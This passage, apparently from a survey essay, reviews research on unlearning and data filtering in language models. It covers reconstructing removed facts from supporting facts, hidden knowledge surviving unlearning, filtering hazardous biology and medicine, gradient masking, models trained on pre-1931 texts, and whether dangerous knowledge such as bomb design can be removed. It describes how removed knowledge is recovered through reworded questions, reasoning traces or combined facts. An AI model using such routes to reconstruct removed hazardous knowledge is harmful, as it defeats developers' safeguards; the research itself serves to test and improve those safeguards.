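Rules are harder to find for real facts. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. The retained facts are good evidence that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but they don't prove it, because meteorites form craters too. Wei and colleagues therefore ask how strongly the remaining facts support the lost one.

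The researchers took 200 facts, which each of two models had learned, from a database built largely from Wikipedia. After making a model unlearn a fact, they asked it about related facts, following chains of up to three steps, and kept the ones it affirmed with enough confidence. They then gave these to a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which was told to use only those facts and rate from 0 to 5 how certain one could be of the removed fact. The final score is the average proportion by which unlearning lowers this rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6.

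Wei and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model, unlearning method and training format. In most of them, the score was at least 20% lower when the judge saw the related facts than when it saw only the model's confidence in the target. In more than half, it was over 30% lower. Some of these percentages come from methods that had hardly removed anything in the first place. One scored 0.027 on Llama 3 without the related facts and 0.007 with them, a drop of 74%. A more successful combination on the same model dropped from 0.690 to 0.585.

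That combination also shows that supporting facts can be removed without removing most other neighbors. Llama 3 lost about 94% of the facts that had supported the targets, while about 94% of its answers on other nearby facts stayed the same. The same method and format had almost no effect on the second model, Qwen 2.5, so the combination did not work reliably across models.

One of the removed facts was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto, which the unlearned model no longer affirmed with confidence. But it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the removed fact from these two. That inference is open to doubt, since a company can own a building that its best-known architects didn't design. Wei and colleagues checked the judge against three doctoral students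 on 50 targets, and the ratings agreed closely. The students tended to overlook ways to infer the removed fact when the list had 50 or 100 facts, while the judge sometimes missed an inference with several steps.

### Cutting the paths

If supporting facts let a model work out a removed fact, one could remove them too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* tests this on the Harry Potter novels, with two models from 2026, Qwen 3.5 (27 billion weights) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). For example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it if it still knows that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The two facts about their parents form a supporting path.

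The paper compares three forget sets. The first contains only the target facts. The second adds every supporting fact that the researchers' search found. The third adds only a cut, which includes at least one fact from every path the search found. Many cuts meet this condition, so the researchers choose the one with the lowest total penalty. Removing a fact carries a larger penalty the more confident the model is in it. This method is close to kernel contraction with a penalty for giving up each belief.

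The forgetting score concerns only the supporting paths and ignores the target itself. The researchers turn each supporting fact into a multiple-choice question. A path counts as broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong, and as partly broken if the model has become less confident in its weakest fact. A score of 1 means that every path is broken. To measure collateral damage, they check how many answers stay the same on other facts about the same characters and their connections. These are the results for one unlearning method, negative preference optimization with extra training on the retain set:

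| Forget set | Gemma 4: forgetting | Gemma 4: nearby answers kept | Qwen 3.5: forgetting | Qwen 3.5: nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

Removing everything broke almost every path in Gemma 4 but changed four-fifths of its answers about the surrounding facts. The cut changed far fewer of those answers but also broke fewer paths. In Qwen 3.5, the cut came close to the best result on both measures. In both models, the cut also scored higher on forgetting than removing the targets alone when used with four other unlearning methods.

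A molecularist would welcome these results, since some neighbors had to be removed but most could stay. However, the results concern what a fact follows from, and leave open what makes a concept the concept it is. How much else must be removed also seems to depend as much on the model as on the story, even though the story's facts, such as Ron and Ginny having the same parents, are the same for each model.

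A high forgetting score can mean little on its own, because a model that has stopped working also has no intact supporting paths. When plain gradient ascent removed all the supporting facts from Gemma 4, the forgetting score was a perfect 1.000, but none of the nearby answers stayed the same, and the score on a general reasoning test fell from 0.814 to zero.

Scores are surprisingly high in places even when the forget set contains only the targets, without their supporting facts. On Qwen 3.5, four of the five methods scored about 0.8. One target may well be a supporting fact for another, since the targets all come from the same novels and often concern the same families. Ordinary spillover to similar facts probably contributed too.

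The researchers used the 100 facts with the most supporting paths in each model. That suits a test of whether cutting paths works, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary facts have such paths. Ron's relation to Ginny can be inferred from half a dozen other facts, while an invented professor's office number can't be inferred from any. Many removal requests concern facts like the office number, such as a private address or telephone number, which may have few or no supporting facts.

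### Who does the reasoning?

None of these experiments had the unlearned model work out the target. Wu and colleagues applied their rules, Wei and colleagues used a judge, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* counted broken paths. These tests are enough for some purposes, because a user can do the reasoning instead of the model. Wu and colleagues imagine a person who asks the model who Camila's husband is, then who Wyatt's father is, and draws the conclusion without its help.

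If the user can't work out the removed fact, it matters whether the model can. The model may fail even if it still knows the facts that imply the removed one. In an experiment reported in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models learned each fact perfectly. When they wrote out their reasoning, they were good at new questions that required combining two of the facts, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

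The difficulty seems to lie in the second step. To name the father of a woman's husband, a model has to retrieve the husband, then use him to find the father. According to research summarized in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often retrieves the person in the middle correctly, but its later layers then fail to use that result. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) presents a different way of writing new facts into a model that makes such questions easier for it to answer, so the failure isn't inevitable.

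Wu and colleagues' models had also learned about the families through extra training. Even with both supporting facts about Camila intact, a model quite possibly could not have named her child without writing down the steps. In that case, a tester who asked only for a quick answer would have judged the removal successful, and it would have been successful for uses that involve only quick answers.

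Current reasoning models write down their steps before they answer, in a passage called a reasoning trace. This makes supporting facts left in the model a much more serious problem, and recent work on unlearning has begun to take this into account. *REDaCT* (2026) defines the aim of unlearning in such models as preventing the forgotten information from being "revealed or indirectly reconstructed through reasoning traces". *GONE* (2026), a benchmark for deep unlearning, includes questions that require chaining two or three facts. *CiPO* (2026) has another model read the reasoning trace and rate from 0 to 1 how far it "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" the forgotten item.

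That rating gives the same mark to a trace that names Wyatt Ross because the fact was never removed from the weights and to one that works him out from Xavier, though ideally it would distinguish them.

### Hidden knowledge and re-derived knowledge

Researchers have often recovered knowledge that a model appeared to have unlearned, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for six unlearning methods. These results are mostly evidence that the fact was still in the model, rather than that a model can always work out a removed fact from its neighbors.

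Hidden knowledge remains in a model's weights, although the model no longer shows it when asked in the usual way. Re-derived knowledge is knowledge that the model has lost, or never had, and works out from other information. Suppose a witness denies knowing where a meeting took place, but later names the street. She may have remembered it all along, or she may have forgotten it and worked it out from a train ticket in her coat. Her answer is the same in both cases, so the questioner can't tell from it which happened.

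There is plenty of evidence that models can keep hidden knowledge after unlearning. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 15 unlearning methods and found that the altered models still gave the removed answers to reworded questions and still held the target facts in their middle layers. Neither finding requires the model to infer anything from supporting facts. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, also distinguishes between removing knowledge from a model's weights and only suppressing it on the surface, and credits surveys such as *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) with stressing the difference.

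A question with several steps tests re-derivation only if the forgotten fact is the conclusion the model has to reach. Qian and colleagues made models forget facts such as Louis Joseph's French citizenship, and then asked on which continent he held citizenship. A model that answers "Europe" may have used the citizenship it was supposed to have forgotten, or it may have learned the continent separately, as with Tom Cruise and North America. In either case, it hasn't worked out that he was French, because the forgotten fact is a step on the way to the answer and nothing in the question leads back to it.

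In their results, the effect of unlearning depended on the form of the question. On Llama 3.1, one method lowered accuracy by 59% on direct questions but only by 28% on questions that require reasoning backward from a false consequence. In a few cases, accuracy on such indirect questions rose after unlearning.

If the removed fact is still hidden in the model, the developer needs a more thorough way of removing it, and can leave its neighbors alone. If the model instead re-derives the fact from others, the developer has to remove those supporting facts or accept that the model can work it out.

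In principle, one could test whether a fact was hidden or re-derived by removing the facts that support it, since the model would still be able to produce it only if it was hidden. In practice, unlearning the supporting facts is likely to damage the hidden fact too, because damage spreads to similar facts. The reasoning trace helps only a little, because a model could recall that Camila's child is Wyatt and then write down steps that lead there. A cleaner test would compare the unlearned model with one that had learned the supporting facts but never the target. The second model could succeed only by inference.

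### Forgetting a result and finding it again

Yang proposes using this problem to test whether a model can make scientific discoveries or only repeats what it has read. Researchers would remove a known result and see whether the model finds it again. This is called ablation, an experiment in which scientists remove a part and observe what the rest can do.

Under the proposal, researchers would first list the result's "forget-closure", which includes every statement and paraphrase of it and the intermediate results and chains of reasoning that lead to it. They would then remove all of this from the model and check for leftovers, including traces in its internal activity. Finally, they would give the model a set of permitted axioms and tools and ask it to produce the result in a form that a machine can check, such as a proof of a theorem that passes the proof checker Lean, or a program for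 an algorithm that passes hidden tests. Yang suggests starting with a theorem of moderate difficulty, or with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a long text without rereading letters it has already matched. The paper contains no experiments.

Mathematics shows a limit of the formal definition of deep unlearning. A theorem follows from its axioms, so it stays in the deductive closure as long as the axioms and rules of inference remain. By Wu and colleagues' definition, nobody could deeply unlearn the theorem without removing some of those axioms or rules, which much of the rest of mathematics also depends on. Yang's test works only because a theorem can follow from the axioms without being findable from them. The intermediate results that Yang wants to remove shorten the derivation of the theorem but add nothing to what the axioms imply.

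So for items like these, the right standard is what a particular reasoner can work out, not the closure. The two standards hardly differ for Camila's family, where every inference is one short step, but they differ greatly for a theorem whose proof takes fifty pages.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Yang's idea experimentally in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, but they removed only the algorithm and left the knowledge that supports it. This change makes the experiment a weaker test of discovery but a better test of re-derivation. It is the closest experiment so far to a direct test of whether an unlearned model can work out what was removed.

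They chose 20 well-known algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion weights, two of which write out their reasoning at length. For each algorithm, they trained the model to give readable answers to questions about it without revealing how it works. Afterward, on average, 90% to 96% of the answers to test questions revealed nothing. They then set a programming problem that requires a method as fast as the removed algorithm. The model could run its code and submit a solution, and if the solution failed, a second copy of the trained model commented on what had gone wrong. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm with no hint, 128 with a general hint, and 128 with a step-by-step description.

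These are some of the success rates for the largest model, a 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, in percent:

| Algorithm | Problem it solves | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Largest sum of neighboring numbers in a list | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Dijkstra | Shortest route through a network | 88.3 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Euclid | Greatest common divisor | 37.5 | 40.6 | 67.2 |
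| Moore | Item that makes up most of a list | 0.0 | 3.1 | 87.5 |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Finding a word in a text | 0.0 | 3.1 | 85.9 |
| Strassen | Multiplying large tables of numbers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

Before unlearning, the two reasoning models had solved almost all the problems. Afterwards, without hints, at least one model rediscovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, and no model rediscovered the other nine. Difficulty explains much of the pattern. The models recovered all but one of the 12 algorithms with low difficulty ratings on a Chinese programming site's scale, and none of the six with high ratings. The exception was Moore's method, which is only a few lines long but depends on a trick that few people would think of.

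Writing out the reasoning helped a great deal. Of two versions of the four-billion-weight Qwen 3, the one that reasons at length succeeded in 30.1% of attempts without hints, compared with 6.6% for the one that doesn't. Feedback also helped, but only with algorithms the model could already find without it. When the reasoning version got no feedback, it tended to write less after each failure and then give up, and its success rate was 20.5%. Comments from a much stronger model raised the rate to 36.6%. The reasoning version found ten of the 20 algorithms in all three cases.

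### Memory, avoidance and damage

Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, because some of the successes may come from memory that survived the unlearning. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, was the hardest to remove from Gemma, and roughly a quarter of the model's answers to the test questions still contained something about it, so the success rate of 88.3% is weak evidence of re-derivation. Kadane's algorithm is a better example. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 showed no knowledge of it in any of the test questions and still produced it in 96.1% of attempts. Some memory that the questions didn't reach could have survived, but the method is simple enough for a competent programmer to find in an afternoon, so inference is the more natural explanation.

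The limit may also be too low. The training rewarded the models for not revealing an algorithm, so they may have learned to avoid it even when it is the solution to a problem. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving programming problems out of the forget set. The models succeeded when given step-by-step hints, which suggests that they could still write the programs, but following instructions is easier than coming up with an idea they have learned to avoid.

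Collateral damage explains some of the failures. After Gemma lost the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest cost, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2 to 53.3, so it might have failed at any hard problem. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 also failed to recover the algorithm, but its score on the competition fell only from 81.3 to 80.0.

A second experiment shows how much ordinary problem-solving depends on recall. Zhao and colleagues took four reasoning models that had not unlearned anything, the largest with 31 billion weights, and only stopped them from writing the algorithm's name. The models' success rate fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points. The knowledge was all still in the weights, but without the name the models often failed to recall the algorithm and often failed to work it out from scratch. A model can therefore fail a test of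 re-derivation even when its weights still contain the answer, and it can also pass by remembering the answer.

This is reasonable evidence that small models can work out simple things they have lost but fail at harder ones. It is much weaker evidence about larger models. The strongest models of 2026 are far better at mathematics and programming than any model from which Zhao and colleagues removed an algorithm, and they might find several of the missing nine from the same supporting facts. A developer who removes an item but leaves the supporting facts is relying on the model being unable to infer it, and would have to test this again with every more capable model.

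## Does it help never to teach it?

Unlearning may leave the unwanted knowledge hidden in the weights, and it tends to damage related knowledge. Data filtering avoids the first problem because the model never learns the unwanted material. Whether it also avoids the second depends on what causes the damage. If the cause is shared weights, separating two subjects before training should do less damage than trying to separate them afterward. But if a model needs biology to understand medicine, leaving biology out of the training data will also weaken its knowledge of medicine, however the weights are arranged.

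### Leaving out documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They wanted to keep out the hazardous biology covered by the WMDP benchmark, knowledge that lies between general science and instructions for weapons.

The researchers first had a language model extract characteristic terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into training. The stricter of two filters removed all the rest. The milder one did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept roughly half of them. The filtered models still processed as much text as an unfiltered one, because some of the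 remaining documents appeared twice in their training data.

Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the benchmark's biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. To test whether the knowledge was missing, O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the list of options alone. In a harder test, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. On multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, though some methods that alter a model after training lowered the score further.

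O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology. They counted high-school and college biology as knowledge to keep, but not virology or medical genomics, which overlap too much with the hazardous material. Their results therefore don't show whether filtering spares the nearest neighbors, such as virology, which fell to the level of guessing when Li and colleagues used CUT.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions about biology papers, and filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when given a paper's abstract. So filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read about them. A molecularist would expect this, since ordinary biology supplies most of the concepts. However, the test was easy. The model writing the questions was told to make them trivial for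 a nonexpert with the abstract at hand, and a nonexpert can often find the right sentence without understanding it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the filtered models on false information about the missing subject. They had a model rewrite documents on the subject to make them false, and mixed these into the last stage of training. The false documents still used the subject's vocabulary, and they often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

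Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. The explanation in *Deep Ignorance* is that scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents, while a model can produce toxic language without precise knowledge.

### Leaving out words

A model can learn a good deal from a few words in a harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered single tokens, which are words or parts of words, to try to remove medicine while protecting the neighboring subject of biology.

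The researchers labeled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, and picked out 600 features that respond to medical text. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of them. The label then spreads to adjacent tokens that activate at least one, so that it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Labeling all the training data this way would have taken too much computation, so they labeled a sample and trained a small classifier on it. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

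In one version of the method, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The other version replaces them with a blank.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens removed less knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents did. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, the model trained with blanks in place of the filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

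On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. Filtering tokens lowered scores slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. Graded holism predicts this pattern, but an atomist can attribute the drop in biology to classifier errors. Medicine and biology share many words, so an imperfect classifier will filter out some biology too.

The filtered models could repeat a medical word from a health question, much as Mrs. T could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but they almost always misused it. One answer included the statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Yet the models' internal activity distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, though it was much less useful for distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to decline health questions, the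 one that had seen blanks declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more questions on other subjects.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects text about medicine, although some text on other subjects can also make a model better at medicine. Supporting facts from those subjects could easily have this effect, and the filter leaves them in.

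### Weights that can be thrown away

Filters also sometimes misidentify the text they target. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), O'Brien and colleagues' filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A more selective filter would leave more harmless documents in the training data, but also more hazardous ones.

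Their alternative is selective gradient masking, the technique that Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary how entangled biology was with other subjects. The model trains on everything, but the target subject goes into weights that the developer can delete. The developer divides the weights into a small reserved part, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, and the rest, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

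- On text labeled as the target, it works out a change for every weight but applies only the changes to $\theta_{\text{forget}}$.
- On text that is clearly about something else, it switches $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ off, so that the other weights learn to do without it.
- On all remaining text, it changes every weight as usual.

At the end of training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}} = 0$. A copy saved before this step still has the knowledge, so one training run can produce a full model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else.

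Shilov and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia with a model of 254 million weights. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They compared this masked model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model. It kept more knowledge of the adjacent subjects than the strictly filtered model did, but less than the weakly filtered one. Masking needed 5% to 6% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general knowledge.

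Masking handles unlabeled biology better than filtering does. If an article on cancer includes an unlabeled explanation of cell division, a filter either drops the article or lets the model learn all of it. With masking, the model already relies largely on the reserved weights to process biology, so training on the unlabeled passage mainly changes those weights.

Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on simple stories in English and Spanish. When they hid the labels on a fifth of the Spanish text, the model retained only as much from that text as an ordinary model would learn from less than 1% of it. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest one tested had only 64 million weights.

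With the weak filter, the model trained without biology articles was worse at predicting the adjacent subjects than the model trained on everything, although it had spent slightly more of its training on them. Nobody had altered its weights to remove anything, so unlearning can't have caused the loss. Biology articles evidently teach a model things that help it predict medical ones. A holist could say that the model's medical concepts are poorer, and an atomist that it has the same concepts but fewer facts. Either way, removing a subject would probably make a model worse at neighboring subjects even if they shared no weights with the one removed.

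### The same facts in different sentences

The wording of the training text matters too. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models the same invented facts in different sentences, then made the models unlearn some of them. They used 862 facts about families and biographies, taken from the study that introduced deep unlearning, and 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors.

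Facts to be unlearned were harder to remove from models trained on three wordings of each instead of one. When the facts that should stay had appeared in three wordings, removal did less harm. When both groups of facts had three wordings, the overall balance between forgetting and keeping improved. One explanation is that paraphrases lead a model to store a fact in a more orderly way, separately from any particular sentence.

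They also put several facts into one passage, such as a short biography that gives Richard Perry's birthplace, his job as an airline pilot, and the names of his wife and children. Removing one fact while keeping the others was much harder than removing everything in the passage. Removing a single fact was easier when each fact had its own sentence.

Rewording the biography doesn't change how Richard is related to his wife and children. So how hard a fact is to remove depends on how the model learned it as well as on what it implies, as in the biology experiment with different degrees of entanglement.

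The practical advice is to write private details in separate sentences if someone may later ask for their removal. However, the models learned these facts through extra training after they were built. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri leave open whether the advice also works for training from scratch.

### Naming a city from its distances

Filtering a fact out of the training data may leave evidence from which a model can infer it. Ramsey and colleagues' Network A was never trained on the proposition that cats have legs, but classified it as true. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested for such inferences in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

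They called Paris "City 50337" and trained the models on about 5,000 statements of its distance or direction from known cities, for example that it is 16,900 km from Sydney. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. No statement identified the hidden city, all the known cities were at least 2,000 km from it, and the distances contained random errors. The distance from Sydney alone places City 50337 on a large circle around Sydney. With distances from a few more cities, the circles cross at one point.

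When Treutlein and colleagues asked which city the number stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time, without writing down any reasoning. It could also often pick out a typical local food when the other options came from neighboring countries. In another task, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as $x + 14$, could often write out the definition.

The models seem to have made these inferences during training. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the statements about distances into the prompt without allowing written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to make them. Cohen and colleagues found the reverse for edited facts, which models used better when they were in the prompt.

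GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested, but Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could piece together dangerous knowledge this way. They had built datasets full of evidence about one hidden thing, whereas ordinary training data would scatter it among many irrelevant documents.

The result also calls for caution because GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris. It had to work out which familiar city the number stood for, and could then use everything else it had learned about that city. A model trained without any text about Paris might have inferred the right coordinates from the distances, but it could not have inferred the city's name or what people eat there.

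Later work has found that models draw other inferences from training data. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret new examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if it came from the 19th century in other ways too.

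### Models of the past

The most thorough kind of omission is to leave out all text written after a certain date. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), instructions such as "answer as if it were 1913" don't reliably keep later knowledge out of a modern model's answers, especially when that knowledge has only a causal connection to the question. Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-weight model trained on texts published before 1931.

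Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult. Old books come with modern introductions, library stamps and wrong dates. Talkie can name the American president of 1936 and has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* warns that the training data for the standard version of GPT-1900, another such model, includes some text from after 1900.

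Teaching the models to hold a conversation can bring in more of the modern world. Levine and colleagues used modern models for part of this training, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles afterward. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting each training answer to words from an old source passage and a short list of words like "the" and "this".

To see whether the cutoff had worked, both groups measured how improbable their models found descriptions of historical events. If $p$ is the probability that a model gives to a description and $n$ is its length in bytes (roughly, in letters), the measure is

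$$-\frac{\log_2 p}{n}.$$

Luo and colleagues tested models on 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025. The models trained on old texts assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs than to earlier ones, while the probabilities from Llama 3.1, a modern model, changed comparatively little over time. For talkie, the probabilities fell most steeply for events in the 1950s and 1960s and then leveled off.

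A model might deduce a later discovery from the newspapers of 1930, though it can't be expected to deduce an event such as the moon landing. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether talkie can come up with the helicopter, the photocopying process or the ideas in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They report no results from such tests.

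The closest experiment tested programming. Talkie has hardly any knowledge of digital computers, but when given a few Python programs in its prompt, it solved some simple problems. For example, given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, Talkie wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were either a single line or a small change to an example. Larger models trained on old texts did better than smaller ones, though performance improved slowly with size.

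If talkie did arrive at the ideas in Turing's 1936 paper, researchers would still have to rule out that it had picked them up from a stray footnote in its training data. A model can appear to judge a discovery when it is only recalling the historical outcome. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-weight model could tell which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. One pair set Einstein's explanation against that of the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the names and 48% when they were disguised, where guessing would give 50%. However, the test used only five pairs, and the model was right every time on Einstein and Lorentz even with the names disguised.

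### What can be proved and what has to be observed

These models are much weaker than the best current ones, which can infer much more from what they know. That is as much a problem for filtering as for unlearning, because leaving an item out of the training data keeps it from a model only as long as the model can't infer it.

The clearest examples come from mathematics. In a post on Planet Musings, a collection of blogs, a mathematician reports solving enough open problems with GPT Pro in a month to fill ten papers in a semester. "AI is better at proving stuff than us now", the mathematician writes. Nobody had written down the solutions to these problems, so they were absent from the training data as completely as any filter could have made them.

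OpenAI describes a similar case from physics. The physicist Lupsasca had spent months finding hidden symmetries in an equation about how black holes respond to tides. When he gave the equation to GPT-5 Pro with little guidance, it returned the same symmetries after about 18 minutes. Unless the result was already in its training data, the model must have derived it from the equation and general mathematics.

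Models do less well at some other kinds of research. *InquiTree* (2026) found that AI agents did worse on problems from scientific papers published after their training data ended than on those from older papers. This suggests that memory helped them with the older papers, though they may still be able to infer new things.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, explains the difference using a letter in which Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. Zahavy argues that AI is quickly mastering deduction but has no mechanism for the jump. That may soon change, but even a model that could make the jump would need evidence that its axioms were right. A model trained on texts up to 1911 might write down Einstein's equations, but astronomers had to photograph the 1919 eclipse to find out whether the sun bends starlight as much as those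 equations predict.

Leaving a theorem out of the training data hides it only until models are good enough to prove it. A measurement can stay hidden permanently if nothing else in the data implies the result. For example, a model can't work out an invented professor's office number by reasoning. But GPT-3.5 inferred the location of Paris, which is also an observed fact, from other observations, much as astronomers can calculate the date of the next eclipse before it happens. To keep an observed fact from a capable model, a developer may also have to leave out the observations that support it.

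A model with a search engine can look up a published measurement instead of inferring it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use missing information once it is in the prompt. They add that a model probably gives the user little extra help in such cases, because the user could have run the same search.

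## Is dangerous knowledge a unit?

O'Brien and colleagues could filter hazardous biology out of their training data only because experts had already judged which biology was hazardous. That judgment may not match any real division in the subject. Whether it does depends on what makes knowledge dangerous. If the danger comes from a few secrets, a developer can remove those and keep everything else. If it comes from combining ordinary facts, the only thing to remove may be ordinary science. And if it comes from practical skill that no text contains, a language model never had the most important part.

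### Secrets, combinations and skills

A stolen password is dangerous because anyone who has it can get into the account, but nobody can infer it from general knowledge about computers. A model that has learned the password can therefore lose it without losing anything else. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning for a similar reason. Privacy requests concern specific, identifiable data, whereas safety usually requires removing a general ability.

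After the Second World War, many people thought of nuclear weapons as a secret of this kind. The National Security Archive (2025) quotes the weapons designer James Frank describing the belief that "there was some secret to the atomic bomb" that would fit on a few pieces of paper.

Barez and colleagues argue that dangerous knowledge in fields such as chemistry and computer security is different because much of it is also useful, and because a model may combine harmless pieces for a harmful purpose. Even after a successful removal, the model might reconstruct the lost ability from its remaining knowledge or reach the same result another way. The paper surveys problems and reports no experiments of its own, but Zhao and colleagues found that small models rebuilt some of the simpler algorithms they had unlearned.

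Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate the argument with animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer forbids all reasoning about tigers, and the model unlearns TIGER perfectly. It still has CAT, and it needs BIG and STRIPED to reason about zebras. If a user describes a big, striped cat in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again. A model that had never been taught about tigers could do the same, so a better unlearning method would not help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter users' prompts and models' answers.

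The argument is weakened by its example, in which the user already knows what a tiger is. The six basic features can form $2^6 - 1 = 63$ combinations, and nothing in the features shows that the tiger combination matters. Sixty features could form more than $10^{18}$. Which combination to ask about can therefore be a secret too, and removing it would hinder a user who didn't already know it. The argument is stronger when the remaining facts imply the removed one, as in Camila's family, because then the user doesn't have to supply anything.

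The argument that making a weapon depends on practical skill comes from sociology. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". For example, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't write instructions that would teach someone else to do it. If making a weapon depends mainly on tacit knowledge, removing text from a model's training data, or facts from its weights, will make little difference.

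### Three physicists and a library

In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, secretly began the Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown next country that might build a nuclear bomb. Its aim was to see what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design from unclassified sources, according to a declassified report quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year.

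Livermore had to keep classified information from the physicists, much as Levine and colleagues had to keep later history from talkie. The physicists promised to avoid such information, and they communicated with the supervising committee only in writing because a raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the right track. Even so, their report has a section on possible security leaks they came across at the laboratory and in published work.

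The laboratory had planned for one year, but the experiment took three. When it was over, Frank told the physicists that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

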